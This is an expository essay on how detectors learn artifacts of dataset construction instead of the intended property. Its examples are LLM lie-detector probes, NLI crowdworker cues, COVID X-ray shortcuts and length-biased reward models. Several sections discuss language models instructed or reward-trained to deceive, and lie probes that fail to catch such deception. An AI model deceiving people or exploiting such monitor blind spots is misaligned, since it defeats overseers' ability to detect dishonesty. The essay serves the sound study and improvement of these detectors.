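# Detecting a Property or Detecting How the Examples Were Made

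## The property, the artifact and why a test score cannot tell them apart

In machine learning, a detector or classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail, or honest and deceptive answers. Engineers rarely write the sorting rule by hand. They gather examples, label them, and run a training procedure that searches for a rule that reproduces the labels. The way the examples are made leaves traces in them. When these traces correlate with the labels, training can produce a rule that relies on the traces instead of the property the engineers cared about, and that rule will pass the usual tests.

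Lie detection for language models (the systems behind chatbots) is a clear example of this problem. A researcher who needs examples of lies has to get a model to lie, and the easiest way is to ask. The researcher opens half of the conversations with an instruction to be honest and half with an instruction to be dishonest, has the model answer some factual questions, and labels the first half "honest" and the second half "deceptive". If the model always obeys, a classifier that reads only the opening instruction will label every conversation correctly, including any new ones that open with either instruction. But it would be useless on a model that lies without being told to, which is the case that worries people building lie detectors.

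*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that several published lie detectors were trained on data like this, in which the system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of a conversation, reveals the label. A simple version of this method appears in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). One prompt reads "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "an honest" with "a deceptive". The researchers put the same factual statement after each prompt and train a classifier to predict which prompt preceded it.

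How good a stand-in for lying is the instruction? That depends only on how obedient the model is, and Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, works out the rate. Take questions where the dishonest instruction really does call for a lie, and ask each one once under each instruction. Write d_honest and d_deceptive for the share of false answers under the two instructions. Then "the instruction was dishonest" and "the answer was a lie" agree in this fraction of cases:

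½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Lying matches the instruction when the model is told to be honest and does not lie, or is told to be dishonest and does, and each half of the data counts equally. In a simple reporting game, Google's small open model Gemma-2-9B never lied under the honest instruction and always lied under the dishonest one, so the fraction of matching examples was 1. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the dishonest one, which gives 0.785. When Jayabahu weakened the dishonest instruction to a hint, Gemma lied in only 3.8% of cases and the fraction dropped to 0.519, barely above chance. The most obedient model produces the cleanest-looking data, but those data give no way to distinguish lying from being told to lie.

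### Terms

The *target property* is what the detector is supposed to detect, such as deception, answer quality or machine authorship. A *construction artifact* is a feature, such as the opening instruction above, that correlates with the label only because of how people collected, wrote or generated the examples. A *confound* is any feature that correlates with the target property in the data. Every construction artifact is a confound, but a confound can also reflect a correlation that exists outside the dataset.

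Most machine-learning papers use "confounder", "spurious correlation" and "shortcut" more or less interchangeably. In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them correlate although neither causes the other. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends keeping "confounder" for that meaning.

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train on a language model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers hope that activations carry information the model's output does not, for instance that an answer is false. A *reward model* is trained on pairs of responses labeled with which one people preferred, and it learns to give the preferred response the higher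 score. Developers then use the score to train chatbots, so if the reward model gives high scores to something other than quality, the chatbot learns to produce it.

An *on-policy response* is text that the model under study generated itself. Researchers can also insert text written elsewhere as the model's answer, which is called prefilling. The difference matters because a model's activations on inserted text may not resemble its activations on text it generated. Natarajan and colleagues trained on inserted statements and then evaluated on on-policy responses.

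Researchers usually report a detector's performance as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

Detectors can score below 0.5. The standard honest/deceptive probe of Natarajan and colleagues scored 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. A detector with an AUROC of 0.1 separates the examples well but ranks them backwards, so flipping the sign of its scores gives 0.9. A score well below 0.5 therefore suggests that the detector follows a feature that was positively correlated with the property in training but negatively correlated with it in the test.

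The honest/dishonest setup shows how such a drop can happen. Von Klinski and colleagues first tested probes on true answers from a model's ordinary assistant persona and false answers from the same model playing, for example, a flat-earther. They then placed both answers under the flat-earther prompt, so the prompt no longer distinguished true answers from false ones. One published probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The comparison is imperfect because the true answer now violates the prompt and is text the model would probably not have produced there, but the first score plainly did not measure lie detection.

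### When the artifact and the label coincide

The argument behind all this is short. Give each example x a label y, and let T(x) be the target property and A(x) the artifact, each either 0 or 1. Suppose that in everything the researchers collected, A(x) = T(x) = y. Compare a rule that outputs T(x) with a rule that outputs A(x). For any loss function ℓ, the penalty that training assigns to a prediction,

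ℓ(A(x), y) = ℓ(T(x), y) for every x in the data.

The two rules give the same output on every example, so they have the same total loss, accuracy and AUROC. They also score the same on a *held-out test*, which uses examples that the researchers made by the same process but kept out of training. Collecting ten times as much data of the same kind does not help, because each new example adds the same loss to both rules. This is true for any type of classifier, however it was trained. Only an example in which A and T differ can separate the rules.

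D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different classifiers that perform about equally well on held-out data. Choices nobody thinks about can then determine which classifier it returns. They trained systems that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the arbitrary starting values. The systems scored alike on held-out data but behaved differently in stress tests. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the general point that a training objective using data from one source does not determine performance on data from another.

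Jayabahu built a game to separate the two readings of a probe. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should give the true bit to a user who claims to be an ally and the opposite bit to a user who claims to be a rival. If a researcher fits a probe for the true bit on ally conversations only, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are the same label, so a probe fitted for either one has identical weights. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". On rival conversations the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the called-for answer must add up to exactly 1.

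In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals, the probe fitted only on ally conversations scored 0.006 for the true bit. A second probe, fitted on ally and rival conversations together, read the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many examples to learn from, and it may only be reading a leftover copy of the bit, since the prompt states it outright. Even so, the information was in the activations. The first probe's low score therefore doesn't show that the model was hiding the truth, because that probe's training data did not determine which property it would detect.

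A smaller result from the same work perhaps illustrates equal loss most directly. For one wording of the prompt, Jayabahu compared a probe fitted on that wording with one fitted on another. Both classified held-out ally conversations perfectly, but on the rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### A worked example

In the extreme case, the artifact matches the label in every example. More often it matches in most of them, and even then a detector can learn the artifact instead of the property.

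Suppose a team has 1,000 transcripts, 500 deceptive and 500 honest. A script generated most of the deceptive ones and left an extra blank line at the top. The blank line appears in 475 of the deceptive transcripts and 25 of the honest ones, so it matches the label 95% of the time. The best available cue to deception itself is a pattern in what the model says, which is right 85% of the time whether or not the blank line is there. The team trains on 800 transcripts and holds out 200. On average, the blank-line rule gets 760 right in training and 190 right in the held-out test, while the rule based on what the model says gets 680 and 170, so a person or algorithm choosing by score picks the blank-line rule.

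Then the team uses the detector on transcripts from other sources, where blank lines are unrelated to deception. The blank-line rule's score drops to 50%, while the deception rule's score stays at 85%.

A *crossed design* would have exposed this. It is a dataset in which the property and the suspected artifact vary independently, so that all four combinations occur:

| Kind of transcript | In the original 1,000 | In a crossed 1,000 | Blank-line rule correct | Deception rule correct |
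|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, blank line | 475 | 250 | 100% | 85% |
| Deceptive, no blank line | 25 | 250 | 0% | 85% |
| Honest, blank line | 25 | 250 | 0% | 85% |
| Honest, no blank line | 475 | 250 | 100% | 85% |
| Overall accuracy, original data | | | 95% | 85% |
| Overall accuracy, crossed data | | | 50% | 85% |

Each rule works the same way within a given row in both datasets. Only the mix of rows changes, and the 95% depended on that mix.

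Even if the classifier can use both cues, its most accurate policy for yes-or-no verdicts on the original data is always to follow the blank line, because the blank line is right about 77% of the time when it disagrees with the deception cue. A training procedure that produces this policy is working correctly. If the classifier instead outputs a graded score that gives each cue its proper weight, its AUROC is about 0.98 on the original data and 0.675 on the crossed data. An AUROC of 0.675 is harder to interpret than 0.5, because a detector that keeps some of its performance in a new setting looks like one that does detect deception but is less accurate because the setting is harder.

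Two easier checks also work on this example. A *partial-input baseline* is a classifier that doesn't get the information the task requires, such as one that sees only the transcript's formatting. If it succeeds, something other than that information predicts the labels. The prompt-only classifier at the start was a partial-input baseline, as were the hypothesis-only baselines of earlier language research. A *counterfactual pair* is two versions of one example that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. For instance, deleting the blank line from a deceptive transcript should not change a deception detector's output.

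The original 1,000 transcripts contain 50 in which the blank line and the label disagree, so a team that suspected the blank line could check those 50 and see that the rule misclassifies all of them. When the two always agree, there are no such transcripts, however many the team collects. Jayabahu calculates that to expect 25 disagreements, a researcher needs 500 examples if the artifact and the property agree 95% of the time, and 2,500 if they agree 99% of the time.

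Researchers have built the same situation with images many times. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) used handwritten digits in a task of telling 0–4 from 5–9. It flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape could predict the label at best 75% of the time. It also coloured the images red or green so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one half of the training material and 90% in the other. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy on that material, but only 17.1%, far below chance, on a test set where colour matched the label 10% of the time. A network that saw the same images in grey scored about 73% on both.

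Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, matches the four rows of the table almost exactly. Its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) lists 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water in the training set. The background, which is the artifact, therefore matches the label 95% of the time in training. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), the test set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water. The 2026 paper also reports training without the 240 mismatched pictures, so that the background matches the label in every training picture.

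### Why training settles on the easier cue

None of this explains which cue a classifier learns when two predict the label equally well. By the equal-loss argument, the data do not favor either cue. Something else determines which one it learns, and the result is not random.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known account, with a toy example in which a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore separate them by at least three features: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. It did well on new pictures of the same kind but did no better than chance when the stars and moons no longer kept to those positions,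 so it had been using position. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it works on data like the training data but fails on data that differ in the relevant way.

The network relied on position because position was easy for it to learn. How easy a feature is to learn depends on the whole training setup, and Geirhos and colleagues name four parts of it: the network's architecture, the data, the loss function and the optimisation method. A convolutional network, which applies the same filter everywhere in a picture, could not have used the position shortcut. The most common loss function puts little pressure on a network to learn other features once a simple predictor fits, and the standard optimisation methods favour simple functions. More data rarely removes the opportunity for shortcuts, because large datasets also have systematic biases.

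Later experiments made "easy" more precise. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) gave networks several equally valid cues and found that they favoured them in a consistent order, with colour ahead of orientation, for example. It attributes this to the fact that far more settings of a network's weights implement a simple cue than a complicated one, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple one. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues separate a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). Using artificial data in which they could set each independently, they found that deep networks relied on the less predictive cue more than the statistics justified when it was available enough. This happened, for example, when the less predictive cue was right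 85% of the time and the other 90%, but the less predictive cue's signal was 64 times as strong.

Purely linear models showed little of this bias, but this is only limited reassurance about linear probes. An unbiased learner still picks the blank line in the worked example, because the artifact is the better predictor there. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) also found that linear classifiers rely on a spurious cue when training stops after a finite time, even on data where the solution they would eventually reach ignores it, and this reliance can fade extremely slowly. And a linear probe reads the activations of a deep, nonlinear language model, which may already have made some features, plausibly including the wording of the system prompt, much more prominent than others.

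### Overfitting, label noise and real correlates

Held-out tests are designed to catch overfitting. An overfitted classifier has memorised quirks of individual training examples, so it does well on those and badly on new ones from the same source. A classifier that relies on a construction artifact does well on both. The usual remedies for overfitting, more data and simpler models, don't stop a classifier from using an artifact that runs through the whole collection. Favouring simpler models may even make this more likely when the artifact is a simpler rule than the property.

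Label noise means that some labels are wrong. In the blank-line example, every label can be right, and a second team could check all 1,000 by hand without changing any. The two problems do interact. Random label errors lower the score of a rule based on the property, but they don't lower the score of a rule based on the artifact if the artifact follows the recorded labels, errors included. In the coloured-digits example, the flipped labels limited a rule based on shape to 75%, while the colours followed the labels after the flip.

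It is harder to distinguish a construction artifact from a real correlate of the property that stops holding in other settings. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling introduces. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, but if all the waterbird photographs in a collection carry one photographer's signature, that is an accident of how they were collected. Lying has real correlates too. Developers train chatbots to be honest, so a chatbot usually assigns a higher probability to a true answer than to a false one, and a detector that measures this probability will often be right. It fails when the context makes the false answer more probable.

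The practical difference is what the detector loses in a repair. Removing the blank line loses nothing, since it never carried information about deception. Dropping a real correlate lowers accuracy wherever the correlation still holds, so whether to drop it depends on where the detector will run. Some cases are borderline. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink doctors draw around lesions they suspect. The ink carries real information, perhaps including some that the photograph does not show, so a classifier has to use it to get the best test score. But a classifier meant to help with the diagnosis will be given photographs of skin that nobody has marked yet.

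## Early cases, from the tank story to chest X-rays (to 2021)

### The tank story

People who teach machine learning have long illustrated this problem with a story about tanks. In Jeff Kaufman's retelling, *Detecting Tanks* (2015), the US Army wanted a neural network that could spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each set, and found that it classified the other half perfectly. But the network did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it on its own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

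The story probably never happened, but it fits the argument of the previous section. The held-out photographs had the same weather pattern as the training photographs, so only the Pentagon's pictures could distinguish a tank detector from a cloud detector.

The essayist Gwern collected dozens of versions of the tank story for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found that they differ in almost every detail. In a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told a version in 2011 in which two rolls of film had been developed differently. In other versions, the network sorts American tanks from Russian ones, or distinguishes morning from afternoon by the shadows. None of the tellers cites a report of the experiment. The Dreyfuses called the story a "legend", and Kaufman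 noticed that Hubert Dreyfus dropped that word when he reused the passage in a book the same year.

In 1962–63 Laveen Kanal's group at Philco-Ford built a layered classifier to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. He mentioned no failure then or in the 1964 paper he published with N. C. Randall. The group also reduced its photographs to something like outlines, which removes overall brightness, so Gwern doubts that this system could have made the mistake in the tank story.

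The best clue to the story's origin is an email that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin sent to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013. Fredkin remembered a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. He recalled standing up afterwards to say that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy day, so the net might only have learned to tell bright from dim. He did not say that anyone checked. Gwern, who concludes that the story is "definitely not real as usually told", guesses that the talk was about Kanal and Randall's work and that the objection became a finding as people repeated it. Nothing confirms this, and a fifty-year-old memory is weak evidence about details, but it would explain why the story has so many endings and no source.

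Gwern also thinks the story exaggerates the danger, because people would have real examples to tell if biased data often made deployed systems useless. Researchers did build another popular example, the network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, but they trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice. When Torralba and Efros moved image classifiers from one collection of photographs to another in 2011, accuracy fell (from 57% to 36% for cars, in one case) but did not collapse. This challenge is fair, and the cases below partly answer it. In them, researchers measured the failure in widely used data, though not in systems that anyone is known to have relied on.

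### Sentences that give away their labels

The first well-measured case comes from natural language inference (NLI), a standard test of whether a program understands text. The program gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must answer "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, "contradiction" if definitely false, and "neutral" otherwise. The label describes a relation between the two sentences, so a program given only the hypothesis should usually have to guess.

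Training a program to do this takes a lot of labelled pairs. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has about 570,000, collected from crowd workers, people paid online for small tasks. Each worker saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote three hypotheses, one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field," the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). A later dataset, MultiNLI, used the same approach with premises from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other sources.

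In 2018, two groups trained classifiers that never saw the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used an off-the-shelf program that looks only at which words and pairs of adjacent words a sentence contains. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network that reads the words in order. Both did far better than a program that always gives the most common label:

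| Test data | Always the most common label | Gururangan and colleagues, hypothesis only | Poliak and colleagues, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

The clues came from the workers' habits. Someone who writes hundreds of false sentences about photographs soon finds that "sleeping" contradicts nearly any activity and "nobody" contradicts nearly any scene with people. In the sentences that Poliak and colleagues counted, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and 88% of the sentences with "sleeping" were contradictions. "Cat" also signaled contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. For entailments, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "guitar" with "instrument". For neutral sentences,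 they added details the caption didn't settle, such as "tall", "sad" or a reason introduced by "because". These details made neutral sentences longer, so length was also a clue. Gururangan and colleagues trace some of these habits to the example in the instructions, which uses "animals" and "outdoors" and makes its neutral sentence by adding a purpose, catching a stick.

All of these sentences have the right label. "Nobody is outside," for example, contradicts a caption about two people hiking. The problem was the mix of sentences, because workers wrote "nobody" almost only for contradictions.

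### What a hypothesis-only score proves

If a classifier that never saw the premise scores well, the hypotheses must carry information about the labels, but the score alone doesn't show what kind. Poliak and colleagues ran their classifier on ten datasets, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common label, for different reasons. In one dataset, a program had made some of the non-entailed hypotheses by substituting an unsuitable word, which often broke the grammar. The classifier seems to have picked up on the bad grammar, which is a construction artifact. In another dataset, it judged hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". Nobody needs a premise to judge these, and a program that gets them right has learned something true about experts and campaigns.

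A low score from a classifier that sees only hypotheses doesn't show that a dataset is free of clues either, because some clues are visible only to a full model, one that sees both the premise and the hypothesis. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, because workers often made a true sentence by deleting words from the caption.

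To test whether full models use the leak, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On MultiNLI the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the artifacts. The gap is suspicious, but hard examples may also be hard for ordinary reasons. And since the hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard part by definition, a model that scores 72.7% there must be doing something else much of the time.

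A better test changes the premise and leaves the hypothesis alone. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) did this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took 300 SNLI examples that a simpler classifier had labelled correctly, in most cases probably with the help of artifacts, and rewrote each premise by hand so that a different label became correct. One edit changed a girl walking an ox in a green field to a girl riding one through the Sahara, which turned a contradiction into an entailment. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have kept its old answers and got every example wrong. RoBERTa, a widely used language model that they had trained on SNLI, got about 73% right, compared with 91% on the ordinary test. It got only 42% right when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment.

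Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated a similar check in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* and ran it on many models and datasets to see whether other models also used the premise. They replaced each premise with one from a random other example. The new premise is usually unrelated to the hypothesis, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. Models trained on MultiNLI changed it only 47% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. Models trained on RTE, an older and smaller NLI dataset, changed it at least 97% of the time.

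RTE also leaked less, but the size of a leak is a poor guide to how much a model will use it. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading comprehension questions about passages, classifiers that saw only part of the input did very well, yet full models still changed their answers at least about 98% of the time when the researchers swapped in another passage. A leak in the data is a reason to test a particular model.

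The swap test has limits of its own. A model that just counts shared words would pass it, since random pairs share few words. The researchers also had to leave out SNLI, because two random photo captions too often contradict each other. (In a sample of 50 swapped pairs, only 70% were really neutral.)

The obvious repair is to delete the easy examples, but Gururangan and colleagues point out that this can create new artifacts. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for example, makes "no" a sign that the label is *not* contradiction. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead, which is the crossed design from the previous section. Elazar and colleagues tried another repair, adding examples with swapped premises, labelled neutral, to the training data. For one model this raised the share of changed answers from 71.5% to 99.7% and left ordinary accuracy at 89.3%. However,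 the added examples were made in the same way as the test, so the model may have learned mainly to notice when two sentences have nothing in common.

### X-rays from different hospitals

The thousands of workers who wrote sentences for NLI datasets each wrote for all three labels, and their writing habits revealed which label a sentence was meant for. Some medical imaging datasets took the images for their two labels from entirely different places.

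Warning signs appeared before the pandemic. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled chest X-rays from two hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUROC of 0.861. A neural network trained on the pooled images reached 0.931 on held-out images from the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from a third.

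In early 2020 there were few X-rays of patients with COVID-19, and most researchers took theirs from one public collection on GitHub, which doctors and volunteers had assembled from scientific papers and websites. They took X-rays of patients without the disease from older collections. Researchers often reported accuracies above 90% for networks trained on the combination.

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, ran the equivalent of a hypothesis-only baseline. They painted a black square over the middle of each X-ray, hiding most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify which of four collections the image came from. It separated the COVID-19 collection from each of the other three with an AUROC of at least 0.92. A COVID-19 detector tested on this mixture could therefore score very well using only the edges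 of the picture.

They also trained a network to pick out the COVID-19 collection, again with the lungs covered, and tested it against a collection of ordinary X-rays it had not seen in training. The AUROC fell to 0.68 and 0.62 for two of the collections. For the third, made up of children's X-rays, it was 0.36 or 0.42, depending on how they divided the COVID-19 images. Their explanation is that the children's X-rays looked unlike either collection the network had learned to label "not COVID-19", so it classified them with the COVID-19 images.

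Like the NLI baselines, this shows what a detector could do. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) investigated what such detectors actually do. The team didn't have the published systems, so it trained its own using the usual method. DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that researchers tended to publish instructions rather than trained models.

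They built two datasets:

| | X-rays with COVID-19 | X-rays without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408, from the GitHub collection | 112,120, from one US hospital |
| Dataset II | 1,596, from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270, from one hospital in the same region |

Dataset I was built in the usual way, with the images for each diagnosis taken from a different source. Any consistent difference between the GitHub images and the American ones, however trivial, therefore matches the diagnosis every time. DeGrave and colleagues call this "worst-case confounding", and it is the case described in the previous section where an artifact always matches the label. Training a network to ignore where an image came from, a popular repair, can't work here. The source and the diagnosis are the same label, so the network would have to ignore the diagnosis too.

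The networks trained on Dataset I did very well on held-out images from Dataset I but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. The team had expected Dataset II to be a better training set because one research group had published both kinds of image, all from the same region. But networks trained on Dataset II also did well on held-out images from Dataset II and badly on Dataset I.

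The team checked two innocent explanations for the drop. One was that the network was too complex, but simpler networks showed the same gap. The other was that the label "COVID-19" had different meanings in the two datasets. Images in scientific papers probably show visible disease, while the Spanish patients were labeled because of a laboratory test and might have had clear lungs. The gap remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

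### What the explanation methods showed

To find out what the networks were using, the team first used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, arrows added for publication, and laterality markers, which are letters showing the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the collections.

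They then trained a generative adversarial network to redraw X-rays without COVID-19 so that they looked like the ones with it, and the reverse. The network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed markers and changed the borders. The detectors usually gave the redrawn images a different diagnosis. This confirms that the redrawing changed things the detectors used, but it doesn't show which changes mattered.

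The most direct evidence came from editing one feature at a time, which gives something close to a counterfactual pair. The team took one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, and swapped their laterality markers, the letters in the corner that indicate left or right. The detector's log-odds of COVID-19 (the logarithm of the odds it gave to the disease) rose by 13.85 for the healthy patient, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the sick one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the log-odds by 6.57. These numbers describe single images, not an average over the dataset, but they show that the detector responded to features that have no bearing on the disease.

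DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent". At least one, COVID-Net, had been installed in several hospitals, but it was unclear whether doctors used it for diagnosis or only for research. This case therefore does not meet Gwern's challenge to give examples of deployed systems that biased data had made useless.

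### When the external data share the artifact

The usual advice after a failure like this is to test every detector on data from another source. DeGrave and colleagues consider this necessary but not sufficient, because the new data may contain the same shortcut.

A detector that follows only an artifact, like the blank-line rule in the previous section, is right exactly as often as the artifact matches the label. If the two match in 90% of the external cases, the detector passes with 90% accuracy without detecting the property itself. The external data have to break the link between artifact and label, and data from a different hospital may not do that.

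In the X-ray study, some shortcuts also worked in new hospitals. The position of the patient's shoulders differed between sick and healthy patients in both datasets, and the detectors used it. The team also showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front, about as well in new hospitals as in the original ones. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both places, a detector could rely on it and still do well in the new hospitals. The team concluded that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from signs of the disease, because half of it disappeared in new hospitals and some of what remained came from shortcuts that still worked there. The claim about what remained is less certain than the claim about the lost half, because for sex and X-ray direction the team showed that a detector could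 use the shortcut but not that theirs did.

MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset, has a test set of genres that don't occur in its training data. The hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues scored 52.3% on this set, almost the same as the 53.9% it scored on familiar genres. The genres were new, but crowd workers had written the hypotheses to the same instructions as those in the training data.

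Replacing human writers with language models may not help either. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave language models nearly the same instructions that the SNLI workers had received. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting data, compared with 72% on SNLI, partly because the models repeated themselves even more than people do. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs, usually as a contradiction. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the human sentences scored 88% on GPT-4's, 16 points higher than on new human ones. Someone who used GPT-4's sentences as an external test of that classifier would have concluded that it generalised very well, although it had never seen a premise.

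For X-rays, DeGrave and Janizek suggested to Physics World that every hospital in a study should supply images both with and without COVID-19. Each hospital's markers and habits would then appear under both labels, so a detector could no longer use them to tell the labels apart. This would not remove differences that occur within every hospital, such as staff positioning very sick patients differently, so they also advised asking clinicians which differences to look for.

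## Reward models that learned length and formatting (2023–2025)

No outside test can settle whether one chatbot response is better than another, in the way a laboratory test can settle whether a patient has COVID-19. Developers therefore train reward models on preferences, which record that a person or a program picked one response over another. This makes it harder to say when a reward model has learned the wrong thing, because a feature such as length may be an artifact of the data or part of what people like.

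### How preference pairs train a reward model

Each training example consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Often a language model writes both responses and a person picks the better one. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the rejected response may also come from an earlier version of the model, a generator built to write bad answers, or a person. The label may also come from another AI or a program that checks answers. The book warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the pairs may teach a preference for a format but not for subtle truthfulness.

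Write R(x, y) for the score that a reward model gives to response y to prompt x. The standard way to turn scores into preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(R(x, y₁)) / [exp(R(x, y₁)) + exp(R(x, y₂))]

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected).

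Only the difference between the two scores matters, so whatever the two responses share, such as their topic, cancels out. Whatever tends to differ between chosen and rejected responses can help the reward model fit the labels. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give the example of a dataset in which 80% of the chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones. A reward model can then reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the word pieces that language models read and write. (A bonus of 1.39 points for the longer response would give it an 80% chance of winning.) *RRM* also proves a version of the equal-loss argument for artifacts that correlate perfectly with quality.

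Developers usually train the chatbot on these scores by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point.

### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much this process depended on length. They used Meta's Llama-7B, a small model by today's standards, and three public datasets that were labeled in different ways. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from the StackExchange forums, with the more upvoted answer labeled as chosen. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, and the prompt determined the label. The rejected response came from a prompt with an addition such as "generate unhelpful outputs". Researchers use honest/dishonest instructions in a similar way to collect lies.

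| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| The same correlation after balancing the data by length | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Wins over the starting model after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
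| Wins over the starting model after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The correlations between length and score, computed across eight responses to the same prompt, are high even though the datasets favour longer responses only mildly. This is possible because a correlation measures how much of the variation in scores goes with length, not how large the bonus for length is. If a reward model learns little else, even a small bonus will account for most of the variation. The training records fit this explanation. For most pairs, the gap between the two scores stayed near zero. Where the gap was large, it usually favoured the longer response, even when that response was the rejected one.

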